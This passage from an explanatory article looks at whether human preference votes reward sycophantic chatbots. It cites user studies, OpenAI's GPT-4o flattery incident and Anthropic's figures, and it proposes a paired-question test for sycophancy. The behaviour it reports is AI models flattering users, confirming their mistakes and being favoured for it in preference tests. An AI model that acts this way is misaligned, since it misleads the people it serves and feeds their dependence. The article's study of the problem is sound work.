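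In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the closest of these studies to a side-by-side comparison, 500 people each had short conversations with all three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

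Sycophancy can also affect what people do after a conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025; published in *Science* in March 2026). In experiments with 2,405 people, talking with a sycophantic model made participants surer they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologise, according to Prism Agenda's summary. A side-by-side vote at the end of such a conversation would reward the model for these effects.

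Together, these experiments are good evidence that people tend to like chatbots that take their side. The evidence is weaker for factual questions, because most of the experiments involved opinions or personal conflicts. The most relevant finding on persuasive rather than agreeable answers is the earlier one that crowdworkers overlook more errors in assertive text, which suggests that raters can choose a wrong answer unintentionally.

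### The case for keeping preference tests

Developers still have reason to ask people what they prefer. LMArena's team, quoted by The Decoder, argued that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". A fixed benchmark cannot establish whether an email to a landlord sounds too harsh, or whether an explanation suits someone who has never rented before. Live votes also use new prompts, which a model cannot have memorised from its training data.

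The GPT-4o case supports this defence as well as the criticism. OpenAI's fixed tests missed the flattery too, and users' complaints helped expose it within days. The users' judgement was informative, but OpenAI had relied on the wrong form of it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

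A longer test could help if people tire of flattery, depending on what the developer measures. Users of HH were already coming back more often, so counting visits over a longer period might have favoured it even more. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may result from such problems as well as cause them, but either way it is weak evidence that a chatbot is helping. A developer would learn more by asking users a month later whether the advice turned out to be right.

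The results also depend on what people are asked. In the experiment with three chatbots, people gave feeling understood and getting useful advice as separate reasons, which a single vote would have combined. Hall and Hart's participants likewise gave different answers about enjoyment and learning. But separate questions do not always reveal the problem. When Naveed and Fain asked specifically about trust, participants still trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one.

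Developers can also test for sycophancy directly. In the invented example, the developer could write 300 questions about legal deadlines, each in two forms, one where the tenant asks for the deadline and one where she suggests a wrong deadline and asks for confirmation. If her suggestion lowers the current system's accuracy from 95% to 90% and the candidate's from 95% to 70%, the candidate is more sycophantic, even if raters prefer it.

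The topics should include those where sycophancy is most common. Willison quotes figures from Anthropic, which found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

The developer could then find out why raters choose a sycophantic answer. It would take pairs in which one system corrects the tenant and the other confirms her mistake, and show half of the raters the official rule alongside the responses. If only the raters without the rule prefer the wrong answer, they need better information. If raters who can see the rule still prefer the wrong answer, they value agreement or a gentler tone over accuracy. Rewriting the correction in a warmer tone, with the same facts, would help show whether they are responding to the agreement or the tone.
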